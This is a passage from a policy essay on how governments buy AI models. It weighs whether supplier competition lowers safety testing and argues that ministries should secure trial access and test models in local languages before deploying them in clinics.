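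Other evidence points the opposite way. The United States suspended foreign access to Fable 5 even though this damaged its reputation as a supplier. China expanded its advice on weapons and loss of control while competing harder abroad. If a supplier had dropped a required safety test after facing a rival without one, that would be good evidence of a race to the bottom, but no such case is publicly known among the current offers. These offers never required tests for dangerous capabilities, so competition cannot have removed them, though it may have discouraged suppliers from adding them.

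Buyers could use the rivalry to their advantage. If a ministry gives bidders extra points in a tender for providing test results in local languages, each supplier has a reason to produce them. This would probably work better for a large country or a regional group than for a small ministry making one purchase.

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that access to models and skills has to come before oversight, because officials cannot judge a technology they have never used. They are partly right, since inspectors need access to a model to test it, and experience with ordinary uses helps them ask better questions. Open-weight models are especially useful for testing because a university can examine one without the developer's permission.

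Giving 20 testers access to a model is much cheaper than putting it into every clinic, and easier to reverse. A health ministry could ask for three months of trial access, have nurses and engineers test the model in the languages patients speak, and make the contract depend on the results. If it signs first and trains its inspectors later, they may not find a serious fault until the clinics already rely on the system.
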